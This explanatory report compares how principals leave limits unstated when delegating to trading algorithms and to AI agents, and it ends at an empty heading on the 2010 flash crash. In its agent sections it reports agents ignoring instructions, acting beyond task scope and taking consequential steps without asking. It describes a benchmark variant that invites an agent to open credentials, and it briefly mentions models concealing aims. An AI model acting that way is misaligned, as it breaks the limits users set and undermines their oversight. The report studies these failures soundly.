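# What people leave unsaid when they delegate to trading algorithms and AI agents

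## What does a principal hand over, and what stays unsaid?

An execution algorithm is a computer program that carries out a trading decision somebody has already made. If a fund decides to sell a holding, for example, the program picks the times, sizes and prices of the individual trades. Stock traders used such programs first, and currency traders adopted them in the early 2000s. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study by central bankers under the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that by 2020 the programs handled 10–20% of daily spot currency trading, or about $200–400 billion a day. In a more recent industry study, reported in FX Algo News' *Algos dominate FX execution as sophistication stands out, study finds* (2026), traders described banks' algorithms as their primary way of executing a significant portion of each day's volume.

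An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, with little or no supervision between steps, using tools such as a calendar, a file system or a web browser. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies the model's context and tools and runs its actions. People give agents work in ordinary sentences, such as "tidy this folder", "book the meeting" or "fix the bug".

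Trading algorithms and AI agents both act for a principal, the person or firm that hands over the task and bears the result. The principal puts some wishes into the instruction and leaves others out, often because they seem too obvious to mention. Trading is easier to study because it uses a few standard instructions, and regulators have investigated its worst failures in detail.

### From the fund manager to the exchange

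Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 300,000 shares of a company whose stock trades at about $40. The numbers are invented, but the order follows the usual route at large investment firms. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes that route. The manager enters the order in a system that tracks the firm's positions and cash. There it must pass checks against internal rules and legal obligations, and the firm may merge it with colleagues' orders to sell the same stock. The order then moves to a second system, on the trading desk, where a trader decides how to sell.

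In a report whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), staff of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote that a trader can pass an order to an intermediary, enter it manually, or use an execution algorithm. They described this as a choice about how much human judgment to involve, but it is also a choice about who carries the risk. A dealer who quotes one price for the whole amount takes on the risk and charges for it. A client who uses an algorithm keeps the risk until the last trade and, as BIS points out, learns the average price only at the end.

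In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (2010), Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, described what happens after a client picks an algorithm. The client makes a few clicks on a drop-down menu, perhaps choosing the period for the trade, the largest share of market volume it may make up, and how much of the order other traders can see. The client then clicks "OK", and the program starts sending orders.

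A parent order is the whole order as the broker's algorithm receives it. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026), which puts language models in the execution algorithm's role, defines it by the stock, whether to buy or sell, the start time, the end time and the quantity. Clients can also set a worst acceptable price and a cap on their share of the trading volume. None of these items gives the fund's reason for selling. A manager who must raise cash by Friday and one who finds the stock a little expensive can send identical orders, even though they would want the algorithm to respond very differently if the price fell by a tenth at noon.

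The algorithm divides the parent order into child orders, the small orders that reach the exchanges. Beason and Wahal examined 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one large broker between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was worth $287,000, lasted 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, 38 of which led to a trade. The median order was worth $17,000, so a minority of large orders pulls the averages up. A trader with suitable systems can watch this on a screen and cancel the rest of the order, but the algorithm sends each child order without waiting for approval.

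### Why divide the order?

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Traders use two basic kinds of order, which the SEC's *Understanding Order Types* explains for ordinary investors. A market order generally trades at once at the best available price, but that price isn't guaranteed. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade.

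Suppose the best standing offers to buy the manager's stock are for 2,000 shares at $40.00, 3,000 at $39.99 and 5,000 at $39.98. A market order to sell 10,000 shares uses up all three and brings in an average of $39.987 a share, a small loss from the best price. But the manager has thirty times as many shares to sell, and the remaining offers are at lower prices. How much lower depends on the market's liquidity, which Gensler defined as how easily people can buy or sell given amounts without much effect on the price.

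Market impact is the price movement that a trader's own orders cause. It happens partly because the orders use up the standing offers, and partly because other traders lower what they will pay once they suspect that a big seller is at work. Beason and Wahal found evidence of this second effect. Ten seconds after an algorithm submitted a child order priced to trade immediately, quotes had moved by about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Even child orders that waited in the book, and might never trade, moved quotes by 0.84 of a basis point. So dividing an order reduces its impact but doesn't eliminate it.

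Selling slowly creates timing risk, because the price may fall over the afternoon for reasons unrelated to the seller while some shares are still unsold. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which slower trading reduces market impact but increases timing risk. BIS adds the certainty of finishing as a third consideration and concludes that no algorithm can do best on all three. The right balance depends on what the principal cares about, and the settings are the software's only information about that.

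Almost all the child orders in Beason and Wahal's data had their own price limits; fewer than 0.4% were market orders. These limits don't give the manager enough protection in a falling market, because the algorithm bases the price of each new child order on the current market and can keep selling at lower and lower prices. Only a price limit on the parent order sets a minimum price for the whole sale.

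### The main families of algorithm

The simplest type, called TWAP (time-weighted average price), spreads the order evenly over time. Over five hours it would sell the manager's 300,000 shares at about 1,000 a minute, usually with some randomness so that others cannot spot the pattern. BIS found it to be the most widely used type in currency markets. VWAP (volume-weighted average price) algorithms instead sell more in the hours that are normally busy. They are designed to match the average price of all the day's trading.

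A participation algorithm tracks market volume and keeps the client's share at a chosen percentage. It speeds up when the market is busy and slows down when it is quiet, so nobody can say beforehand when it will finish. An arrival-price algorithm, also called implementation shortfall, uses the market price when the order began as its benchmark. It tends to sell more at the start, before the price has had time to drift, and the client can set how strongly it favors early selling.

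Other families include algorithms that search for large counterparties across exchanges and private venues. *Bayesian Trading Cost Analysis and Ranking of Broker Algorithms* (2019) separates these liquidity-seeking programs from scheduled ones. It lists the portfolio manager's instructions, the details of the order and the trader's personal preferences as factors that often decide which scheduled algorithm is used. The algorithm family is therefore part of the instruction, and the person who chooses it may not be the person who wanted the sale.

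### Handing a task to an AI agent

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with older automated systems, which follow a predefined workflow with a fixed set of actions. An agent has to interpret a vague request in plain language, so the user hands over both the task and a good deal of discretion over how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise treats delegation as more than splitting up work, since it transfers authority and responsibility and needs clear boundaries. It calls for stricter control over tasks whose effects can't be undone, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an external email.

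An agent with no conflicting interests can still do damage if nobody has told it what limits to observe. This is mostly a different difficulty from the principal-agent problem that economists have long studied, in which the agent has interests of its own and may act on them. An execution algorithm has no interests, and Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda either, although they note experiments in which models did conceal aims.

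Delegating to a trading algorithm and delegating to an AI agent differ most in what an omission means. A blank on an order form has a fixed meaning, which a careful trader can find out in advance. An empty price field, for example, means that any price is acceptable. The form is also short, so the trader can't express a wish that has no field. A principal can write any limit into a request to an AI agent, but a limit left out has no agreed meaning. The agent may guess it correctly, ask about it, or go ahead as if it did not exist.

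### Goal, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the information an instruction can lack into goal, context and constraints. The goal is the intended final state, including what counts as finished. The context is the information needed to get there, such as which files, people or sources the task concerns. The constraints are the limits on how the agent may do it, including permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things to leave untouched. The benchmark takes 48 computer tasks and rewrites each so that one kind of information is ambiguous or missing.

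The fund manager could leave out the goal by telling the trader to "lighten up" on the stock, without giving a quantity or a way to tell when the job is done. In a comparable office task from AM-BENCH, the complete instruction is to report the number of lines in a text file as a single integer. A vaguer version is to provide "a suitable summary", and the barest names the file but no particular task.

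Context is missing if a manager says to sell 300,000 shares of a company with two share classes but doesn't name the class. Huang and colleagues use a sales report as an office example. The full instruction specifies which data source is authoritative. The weaker versions leave this out, while the agent can still access neighbouring and archived data.

A constraint is missing if, for example, the manager would rather keep the shares than sell them below $36, but the order has no price limit. In the office task, the agent has to find three possible times for a meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or a packet of validation material that contains credentials. The version without the constraint omits this ban and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". This encourages the breach, which makes it a harsher test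 than only omitting the ban.

An order form protects the principal against some of these gaps better than others. A parent order must specify a stock, a direction and a quantity, which cover most of the goal and much of the context, but a price limit is optional. An agent's task may have no required fields at all. In both cases, a missing constraint is the hardest gap to detect from the result. An agent that does not know what to produce, or from which data, will often produce nothing usable, and the principal notices. But an agent that lacks a constraint can deliver exactly what the principal asked for while breaking a limit the principal never stated. Huang and colleagues therefore score whether the agent finished the task (completion) separately from whether it stayed within the limits (compliance). In their runs, missing constraints greatly reduced compliance but left completion almost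 unchanged.

### Three ways in which a limit can fail

In the simplest version of the $36 floor example, the trader enters the floor, but a software fault makes the agent sell at $35 anyway, breaking a constraint that the principal had stated.

In another case, the manager has a minimum price in mind and has even mentioned it to colleagues, but nobody puts it on the order. The stock is at $40, the sale should be over by lunch, and entering a minimum seems unnecessary. The manager already knows the limit, so a simple question would reveal it.

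Or the manager has never thought about what to do at $30, because the stock has not moved more than a dollar in a day all year. She would honestly say no if asked whether there are any limits. If the question were specifically about $30, she might answer at once, or she might realize that she has no settled view and first want to know why the price had fallen.

The two unstated cases are hard to notice in ordinary trading. While the stock trades near $40, a floor of $36 is a non-binding constraint, meaning it doesn't change the best way to sell. Orders with and without the floor produce the same trades until a day like the one in May 2010, when a large seller's algorithm, set to follow volume without regard to price or time, kept selling into a collapsing market.

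An order form with no price limit doesn't show why the client left it out. In figures from the broker ITG, which Markets Media carried around 2016, just 8% of orders for scheduled algorithms in large US stocks had price limits, compared with 91% for algorithms that trade on venues with hidden orders. Some of the clients behind the other 92% of scheduled orders had surely considered a limit and decided that finishing mattered more. Others had a limit in mind and relied on watching the screen, and some had presumably never considered the matter. Beason and Wahal found significant use of price and volume limits at their broker, so the ITG figures don't show that institutions neglect limits in general. They also found many cancelled orders. By cancelling, a trader can enforce a limit that nobody wrote down, but only while somebody is watching the market and can react in time.

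Users of AI agents report both broken instructions and breached expectations. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task badly. In 13.0% of them, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In 7.5% it acted outside the intended scope of the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. These are shares of complaints, so they are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of problems on Reddit was unrelated to what those users had experienced. Readers also cannot tell from the posts whether a user had the limit in mind beforehand or thought of it only after seeing the damage.

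The survey does contain a hint about that last point. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this kind, and together their answers fell into 14 of the survey's 23 categories. But when shown short concrete scenarios, participants recognised experiences of their own in all 23. The study was about past failures, and anticipating a failure is different from remembering one. Still, if people recognise problems they are shown far better than they can list them unprompted, then asking "is there anything I should avoid?" is probably a poor way to find out what a principal would mind.

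## What do participation rates, price limits and urgency settings tell the algorithm?

Participation rates, price limits and urgency levels are simple rules. An urgency level sets how much extra cost the client will accept to finish sooner. All three work well on an ordinary day, but working through the numbers for a bad day shows their gaps. The fund manager with 300,000 shares to sell at about $40 is again the example.

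### Participation rates

A participation algorithm repeats one short calculation. It measures how many shares the market has traded in the last few seconds or minutes and sells a fixed proportion of that number:

next slice = participation rate × recent market volume

At a rate of 10%, if 20,000 shares changed hands in the last minute, the algorithm sells 2,000 in the next one. Commercial versions are more elaborate. *Order Types*, where the US broker Interactive Brokers publishes its settings, describes a percentage-of-volume algorithm that uses continuously updated volume forecasts, presumably so that its trades don't always lag behind changes in market volume.

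The formula doesn't specify whether "market volume" includes the algorithm's own trades. If it does, a 10% rate means selling one share for every nine that other people trade. If it doesn't, the algorithm sells one share for every ten, which is 9.1% of the total. In general, a rate r that counts the algorithm's own trades requires r/(1 − r) shares for each share that others trade. The difference is small at 10% but large at 50%, the highest rate Interactive Brokers accepts, where the algorithm sells either as many shares as everyone else trades or half as many. In this report, the rate is the algorithm's share of all trading, including its own.

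Market volume includes trades made by other people's algorithms. If five clients each sell the same stock at 10% of market volume, together they account for half of all trading in it, though each chose a modest rate and none can see the others' settings. It is also unclear whether volume should include block trades, which are large and privately negotiated. In an example from Interactive Brokers' *How to Code an IB Algo Order in the Web API* (2021), the algorithm tries to match block volume only if the client switches that option on.

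A sensible participation rate keeps the manager from swamping the market, but it doesn't fix when the sale will end. To sell 300,000 shares at 10%, she needs total trading to reach 3 million shares. If the stock trades a million shares an hour, that takes three hours. On a slow day, at 400,000 an hour, it takes seven and a half, an hour longer than a normal US trading day. In a panic, at 6 million an hour, the algorithm finishes in thirty minutes.

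A participation rate makes the algorithm sell faster when volume rises, which is usually reasonable because a busy market can absorb more selling. But volume also jumps in a panic, when many holders want to get out at once, or when short-term traders pass the same shares back and forth. The algorithm then sells fastest just as buyers are becoming scarce. The large seller of May 2010, whose target was 9% of volume, ran into this problem.

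Interactive Brokers also offers a version in which the rate varies with the price. For a sale, it trades a larger share of volume when the price is high and a smaller share as the price falls. The client sets a minimum share, for which the documented values start at 10%. So this version slows down in a falling market but doesn't stop unless the client also sets a price limit.

### Price limits and the cost of not trading

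If the manager puts a limit of $36 on the parent order, the algorithm won't sell below $36 however busy the market gets. That closes the most dangerous gap in the participation rule, but the algorithm may now fail to sell.

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave investors a way to count that failure as a cost. He compared the real portfolio with a paper portfolio, in which every trade the investor wanted happens at a benchmark price, typically the market price when the investor decides to trade. The implementation shortfall is how much worse the real portfolio does. Chan, Kan and Ma explain in *Computation of Implementation Shortfall for Algorithmic Trading by Sequence Alignment* that it has two parts. Execution cost comes from trading at worse prices than the paper portfolio, and opportunity cost is "the cost of not trading".

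In their example, an investor wants 200 units at 10.12 but buys only 100 at 10.13 and 50 at 10.14. The market then closes at 10.20. The execution cost is 0.01 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 = 2. The investor also missed a gain of 0.08 on each of the 50 units not bought, so the opportunity cost is 4 and the total shortfall is 6. A list of completed trades would not show the opportunity cost, which is two thirds of the total.

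The same calculation shows that the manager's $36 limit is hard to judge in advance. Suppose the stock starts to slide and the algorithm sells 120,000 shares at an average of $38 before the price falls below $36. The execution cost so far is $240,000, and 180,000 shares remain. If the stock closes at $33, the opportunity cost is 180,000 × $7, or $1.26 million, and the total shortfall is $1.5 million. Without the limit, the algorithm might have sold the rest at an average of $34.50, for a total shortfall of $1.23 million, which is $270,000 less than with the limit.

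But suppose the stock recovers and closes at $39.50. Then the unsold shares have lost only 50 cents each, the total shortfall with the limit is $330,000, and the limit has saved $900,000. Whether $36 was a good limit depends on why the price fell, and the order has no field for the reason. An unfinished sale can also cause problems that the closing price doesn't reflect. A manager who needed the cash by Friday will be short of it even if the stock recovers completely.

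Traders can easily overlook the cost of missed trades. Hasbrouck (2015), in *Transaction costs*, notes that people today usually compute the shortfall only on completed trades, and count missed trades separately or not at all. He imagines a hedge fund that tests 100 market orders to buy against 100 limit orders placed at the best bid, in a stock with a 10-cent gap between bid and offer. The market orders cost 5 cents a share more than the midpoint, and the limit orders that fill cost 5 cents less, so the fund concludes that it should use more limit orders. But it has left out the limit orders that never filled, which were for the stocks that went up.

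Hasbrouck then works through a small model in which the offer price starts at $10.00 and moves a cent up or down each minute, with equal chances. A limit order to buy at $9.99 fills on five of the eight possible paths. On the other three, the buyer has to pay the final market price, which is $10.01 on two of them and $10.03 on the third. The average price is $10.00, the same as buying immediately. The model shows that a limit order's apparent savings can disappear when the buyer has to complete the purchase, though Hasbrouck adds that small changes to the model can make the limit order better or worse than buying immediately.

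The gap can be large for whole portfolios as well. *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* applies Perold's idea to standard investment strategies, such as favoring small or cheap companies, and finds that the versions investors could trade earn 2% to 4% a year less than the paper versions.

A client could say what should happen to the unfilled part of an order. Hasbrouck mentions the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Funari order, which works as a limit order during the day and turns whatever is left into a market order at the close. Unlike a plain limit order, it lets a client hold out for a good price but still aim to finish that day regardless. It wouldn't suit a manager who would rather keep the shares than sell below $36.

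### Urgency

An urgency setting suits a trader who has no particular price or share of volume in mind and wants a reasonable balance between selling too fast and too slowly. Arrival-price algorithms build on the standard model of that balance, which comes from *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999).

A seller holds X shares and must sell all of them by time T. Write x(t) for the number still unsold at time t, so that x(0) = X and x(T) = 0. Almgren and Chriss look for the schedule that minimizes

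E + λV

Here E is the expected cost of the sale, or how much less it should bring in, on average, than the value of X shares at the starting price. V is the variance of that cost, a measure of how far it might stray from the average. λ (lambda) is the seller's aversion to risk. A seller with λ = 0 cares only about the average cost, while one with a higher λ will accept a higher average cost for a more certain result.

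The model also includes two facts about the market. Volatility, σ (sigma), is the typical size of the price's random movement over a day. Temporary impact, η (eta), is how much the seller's price drops for each extra share sold per day. In the model, this drop is proportional to selling speed and applies to every share sold at that speed, so the resulting cost grows with the square of the speed. Risk grows with σ² and with the square of the number of shares still unsold.

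For each λ there is one best schedule:

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), where κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

The hyperbolic sine, sinh(z), is (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. It is almost a straight line when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. κ (kappa) combines the seller's risk aversion and the two market conditions into a single speed. The relation for κ is approximate because Almgren and Chriss divide time into short intervals, and it becomes exact as the intervals shrink.

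The formula follows from a trade-off. If the seller sells a share in the morning instead of the afternoon, she carries less risk in between but pushes the morning price down a little further. On the best schedule, no such change makes her better off. This requires x″(t) = κ²x(t), which means that selling slows down at a rate proportional to the shares still held. The sinh formula is the only solution that starts at X shares and ends at none.

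If κT = 2, the fraction unsold halfway through the trading period is sinh(1)/sinh(2) = 1.175/3.627, or about 32%. The algorithm has therefore sold 68% of the order, compared with 50% under an even schedule. For the manager's 300,000 shares, that is about 203,000 sold instead of 150,000. After only a quarter of the period, the algorithm has already sold 41% instead of 25%.

At κT = 2, the part of the expected cost that depends on speed is 19% higher than on an even schedule, and the variance is about a third lower. At κT = 1, that cost is less than 2% higher and the variance is about 12% lower. Almgren and Chriss prove that a small shift from an even schedule toward faster early trading greatly reduces risk for a very small increase in cost. So in their model, an even schedule is never optimal for someone who minds risk at all.

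Their numerical example is a sale of a million shares at $50 over five days, with annual volatility of 30% and λ = 10⁻⁶ per dollar. This gives κ of about 0.6 a day and κT of about 3. This λ means the seller will pay an extra dollar of expected cost to remove a million squared dollars of variance. Few traders could say whether that describes them, so brokers offer settings described in words instead.

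Interactive Brokers' *Arrival Price Algo* ranks four urgency levels, from Passive through Neutral and Aggressive to Get Done, but attaches no numbers to them. The broker also passes orders to other firms' algorithms, and its *CSFB Algorithms* lists the styles Patient, Normal and Aggressive for one of these. One firm's Aggressive setting may not trade at the same speed as another's.

### What an urgency level takes for granted

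The current price does not appear in the formula for x(t). Almgren and Chriss assume that the price follows a random walk, in which past movements give no information about future ones. They prove that under this assumption, a seller who stops halfway and recalculates will get the same schedule for the remaining shares. If the stock falls from $40 to $30 by noon, the algorithm keeps selling as planned. It must also sell every share by time T, because the model requires x(T) = 0.

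So the manager can't use the urgency setting to say that she would rather keep the shares than sell them at $30. A cautious person might even adjust it in the wrong direction, because risk aversion in this model means reluctance to hold the stock. A higher λ therefore makes the algorithm sell sooner, whatever the price.

Almgren and Chriss report an objection to this view from colleagues at the broker ITG, who argued that traders mind a bad result more than they value an equally good one. If so, the best schedule does depend on the current price and on how the sale has gone so far. A trader can't express this preference through a single urgency level.

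The model also assumes that volatility is steady, that impact is known and proportional to trading speed, and that the temporary effect of each slice disappears before the next one. These are fair approximations for a moderate order on a quiet day. But Almgren and Chriss describe η as hard to estimate, because it depends on passing conditions inside the market, and they consider the linear approximation most doubtful for this term.

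If volatility triples, κ triples too, so a sale with κT = 2 now has κT = 6. The recommended schedule then sells 95% of the shares by the halfway point instead of 68%. But volatile markets are often short of buyers, which raises η. If η rises ninefold, κ returns to its old value and the schedule doesn't change. If η rises further, the recommended schedule is slower than the original. Software can try to measure volatility and η during the sale, but a measurement of η from the previous hour may be badly out of date. Selecting "Aggressive" from a menu doesn't tell the software what to do in that situation.

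For events with a known date, such as an earnings announcement, Almgren and Chriss propose that the seller list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, follow one schedule until the announcement, and then switch to another that fits the outcome. They write that any optimal strategy is vulnerable to unanticipated events, and for these they only advise watching the market and reacting swiftly. As a rough substitute, they suggest entering a higher volatility than the true one. That would make the algorithm sell earlier and leave fewer shares exposed, but it still wouldn't make the algorithm stop if something unexpected happened.

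### How the order carries these choices

Investment firms and brokers send each other orders in FIX (Financial Information eXchange), a messaging standard that gives each item of an order a numbered field. Three of these fields were designed for algorithms, and one of them, field 847, identifies the strategy. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains the standard, assigns 1 to VWAP, 2 to participation and 3 to minimizing market impact, and leaves numbers from 1000 upward for the two firms to define between themselves.

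Field 849 holds the participation rate, but its meaning depends on the strategy specified in field 847. According to the FIX Trading Community, the rate is a target for a participation strategy and a ceiling for every other type of order. A rate of 10% therefore requires a participation algorithm to trade more as market volume rises, while an algorithm using another strategy could stay within the limit without trading at all.

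Field 848 in the FIX standard is free text for further details, and the FIX Trading Community says its use is "to be agreed between counterparties". Among these fields, the standard has no separate field or scale for urgency. *Algo order fix tags*, a specification from the Danish bank Saxo, puts urgency in field 848 and the maximum share of volume in field 849, and makes both optional. Since version 5.0, FIX has discouraged the use of these two fields in favor of a list of parameters with their values. A list can hold many more instructions than a single text field, but the broker's software still has to recognize each one.

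Interactive Brokers' 2021 guide describes an algorithm that trades a changing percentage of market volume over the day. It requires only two settings beyond those of the underlying order, the target percentages at the start and at the end. The start time defaults to the market open and the end time to the close. A condition that allows trading only beyond a certain price is optional and has no default. The underlying order needs a price only if the client chooses a limit order. A client who fills in the minimum for a market order therefore gets an algorithm that may trade all day at any price.

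Requiring clients to fill in a price field doesn't necessarily make them think about a limit. Interactive Brokers has an order type that tries to trade at the midpoint between the best bid and offer, with an optional price cap. One of its two programming interfaces requires a price for this order, and the broker tells clients who want no cap to enter 0.

A broker can also treat blank fields differently on its trading screen and in its programming interface. Interactive Brokers' *Jefferies Algorithms*, which covers the investment bank Jefferies' algorithms, explains that some fields have defaults and are optional on the screen, but that a client who sends the order from a program must fill them in. The programmer therefore has to make a choice that a person using the screen may never notice. The broker recommends setting up such an order on the screen first to see the fields' current values.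 It offers these algorithms only in live accounts, so clients can't test a setting with simulated money.

Even when a client states a limit, its meaning can depend on the interface. In one Interactive Brokers interface, 0.1 in a percentage field means 10%. In the 2021 guide to the other interface, the permitted values run from 0.01 to 50, so 0.1 seems to mean 0.1%. A programmer who copied 0.1 from the first interface to the second would get an algorithm that trades at a hundredth of the intended pace.

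### When the settings conflict

Suppose the manager wants all 300,000 shares sold by noon and caps the algorithm at 10% of volume. The market opens at 9:30 and trades a million shares an hour. By noon it has traded 2.5 million, so the cap allows 250,000 and leaves 50,000 unsold. The algorithm must exceed the cap, continue after noon, or stop with the order incomplete, but the manager never said which setting matters most.

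Brokers resolve some of these conflicts with further options. At Interactive Brokers, an arrival-price order stops at its end time even if it is unfinished, unless the client ticks a box that allows trading to continue. Another box is labelled "Attempt completion by EOD" (end of day). The broker explains that the algorithm may still leave part of the order unexecuted if the risk of an overnight price change is smaller than the extra cost of finishing that day. This applies even if the client ticked the box because the sale had to settle that day.

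Its time-weighted algorithm, TWAP, has a "catch up" option for orders that fall behind schedule. If the manager uses it with the $36 limit and the stock spends an hour at $35 before recovering, the algorithm sells nothing during that hour, then presumably trades faster to catch up. The manager may welcome that, or she may want someone to check the news before the selling resumes.

Sometimes the documentation says which setting takes priority. A client using Quantitative Brokers' algorithms can specify when to stop as either a clock time or a number of minutes, and Interactive Brokers' *Quantitative Brokers Algos* states that the clock time prevails if both are present. A duration of −99 means the exchange's closing time. These conventions are arbitrary, but a client can look them up.

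How much the urgency setting matters depends on the end time, and vice versa. Almgren and Chriss call 1/κ the "half-life" of a trade, although it is the time in which the holding falls to about 37% when no deadline is near. In their numerical case it is about 1.7 days, so an algorithm given a month still sells about 95% of the shares in the first five days, and the deadline hardly matters. If the seller allows only two hours, the schedule is almost even and the urgency level has little effect. Order size can matter too. Interactive Brokers warns in *Balance Impact and Risk Algo* that, for a related algorithm that trades options, the urgency choice may be insignificant for smaller orders.

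A volume cap can also override urgency. In a thin market, an algorithm set to Get Done with a 5% cap may end the day with most of the order unfilled. Brokers also define the cap differently. Saxo's applies to the volume traded, while Interactive Brokers expresses the cap on its arrival-price algorithm as a percentage of average daily volume, which may be far from the current day's volume.

The table shows what the client communicates with each setting and what information the algorithm still lacks. It omits the checks that the law requires brokers to add.

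| Setting | Meaning | What remains unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | Keep the algorithm's trading at this share of market volume | The worst acceptable price; when to finish; whether heavy volume is a reason to sell faster or to stop |
| Maximum share of volume | Never trade more than this share | Whether to break the cap, run late or leave shares unsold when the cap prevents completion |
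| Price limit | Never trade at a worse price than this | What to do with the unsold shares; how much an unfinished order would cost the client |
| Urgency | Accept this much extra expected cost to reduce risk | Any price at which to stop; what to do if volatility or market impact changes suddenly |
| Start and end times | Trade only within this period | Whether finishing matters more than the deadline; whether to catch up after an interruption |
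| Completion option | Try to finish, or continue past the end time | How much worse a price the client would accept in order to finish |

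## What happened when a seller set a volume target but no price or time limit?

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no news could explain it. Staff of the SEC and CFTC concluded that the flash crash began with one large sale in an already nervous market. A fund group had given the sale to an execution algorithm set to trade a certain share of market volume, with no price or time limit. The staff published their full account that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and researchers have argued about it ever since.

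The fund group ordered the sale of 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,650 when the index is at 1,113, and the whole order was worth about $4.1 billion. A seller of futures gains when the index drops, so the sale could offset losses on the shares the group owned. The staff didn't name the group, but newspapers identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas.

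### Nineteen minutes of selling

Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed the S&P 500 down 3% that morning. The algorithm started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. Its target was 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the staff passage quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to own the contracts, and others were intermediaries, who buy to resell soon afterwards. Arbitrageurs also bought the futures and sold the matching shares in New York, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

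According to Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, the price then fell 5.12% between 2:40 and 2:45, from 1,113 to 1,056. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had built it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. It stops trading when such a chain would move the price outside a permitted range, which was six index points in either direction for the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the E-mini reached its low for the day,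 1,056, in the same second as the pause.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price began to climb. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 at about 7,300 a minute, almost three times as fast. Anyone who attributes the whole crash to the speed of this one sale has to explain why the price recovered while the algorithm was selling faster.

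### How trading volume sped up the seller

To sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume, the algorithm needed the whole market to trade about 833,000 contracts (75,000 ÷ 0.09). An early presentation of Kirilenko and colleagues' research, also called *The Flash Crash*, gives an average daily volume of about 2.4 million contracts for the three preceding days, or about 5,900 a minute over the 405 minutes of the trading day that they studied. At that pace, the sale would have taken two hours and twenty minutes, as a trader who checked the 9% setting against an ordinary day would have expected. It took nineteen minutes because the market traded about 44,000 contracts a minute, more than seven times the usual rate.

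Much of the extra volume came from intermediaries trading with one another. They are willing to hold only small positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that over four days, including May 6, the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The fund group wanted to sell more than twelve times that many. Once intermediaries have bought as much as they want, they start to sell, often to other intermediaries who don't want to hold the contracts for long either.

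The staff described an extreme case of this just before the pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and resell within seconds, traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. In the remaining trades, contracts passed from one firm to another without reaching a buyer who would keep them. All of these trades still counted as market volume, and the algorithm sold 9% of market volume.

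A small calculation shows how this can feed on itself. Let S be the number of contracts the algorithm sells in a minute, and B the number that other people trade for unrelated reasons. Suppose that intermediaries resell each of the algorithm's contracts k times within the minute. Total volume is then B + (1 + k)S, and in the next minute the algorithm sells

next S = 0.09 × [B + (1 + k)S]

If nobody resells (k = 0), the algorithm settles at a pace of about 10% of B. If each contract is resold five times, it settles at about 20% of B, and with eight resales, at 47%. With more than about ten resales, 0.09 × (1 + k) is greater than 1 and there is no steady pace, so each minute's sales exceed the last minute's until the order is complete or buyers disappear.

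Nobody measured k on May 6, and unrelated trading also rose, so we can't use the formula to work out how much of the selling speed came from resales. But the formula shows that a 9% target can lead to very different selling speeds in two markets with the same number of final buyers.

High volume doesn't guarantee liquidity, which depends on the buyers who remain, because volume counts only trades that have already happened. At 2:45:28 volume was very high, but if the algorithm had sold with market orders at its average pace up to then, it would have used up all the remaining offers to buy in about 24 seconds.

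The algorithm could not have excluded the resales from its volume figure, because the exchange doesn't publish the identities of buyers and sellers. But the exchange does publish the orders waiting at the ten price levels on either side of the last trade, so an algorithm instructed to slow down when those orders dwindled would have had the data to do so.

Kirilenko and colleagues found no sign that the high-frequency traders' computers malfunctioned. These traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. The pattern for slower market makers did change. The E-mini market doesn't require either group to keep buying.

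### Would a price floor have stopped the sale?

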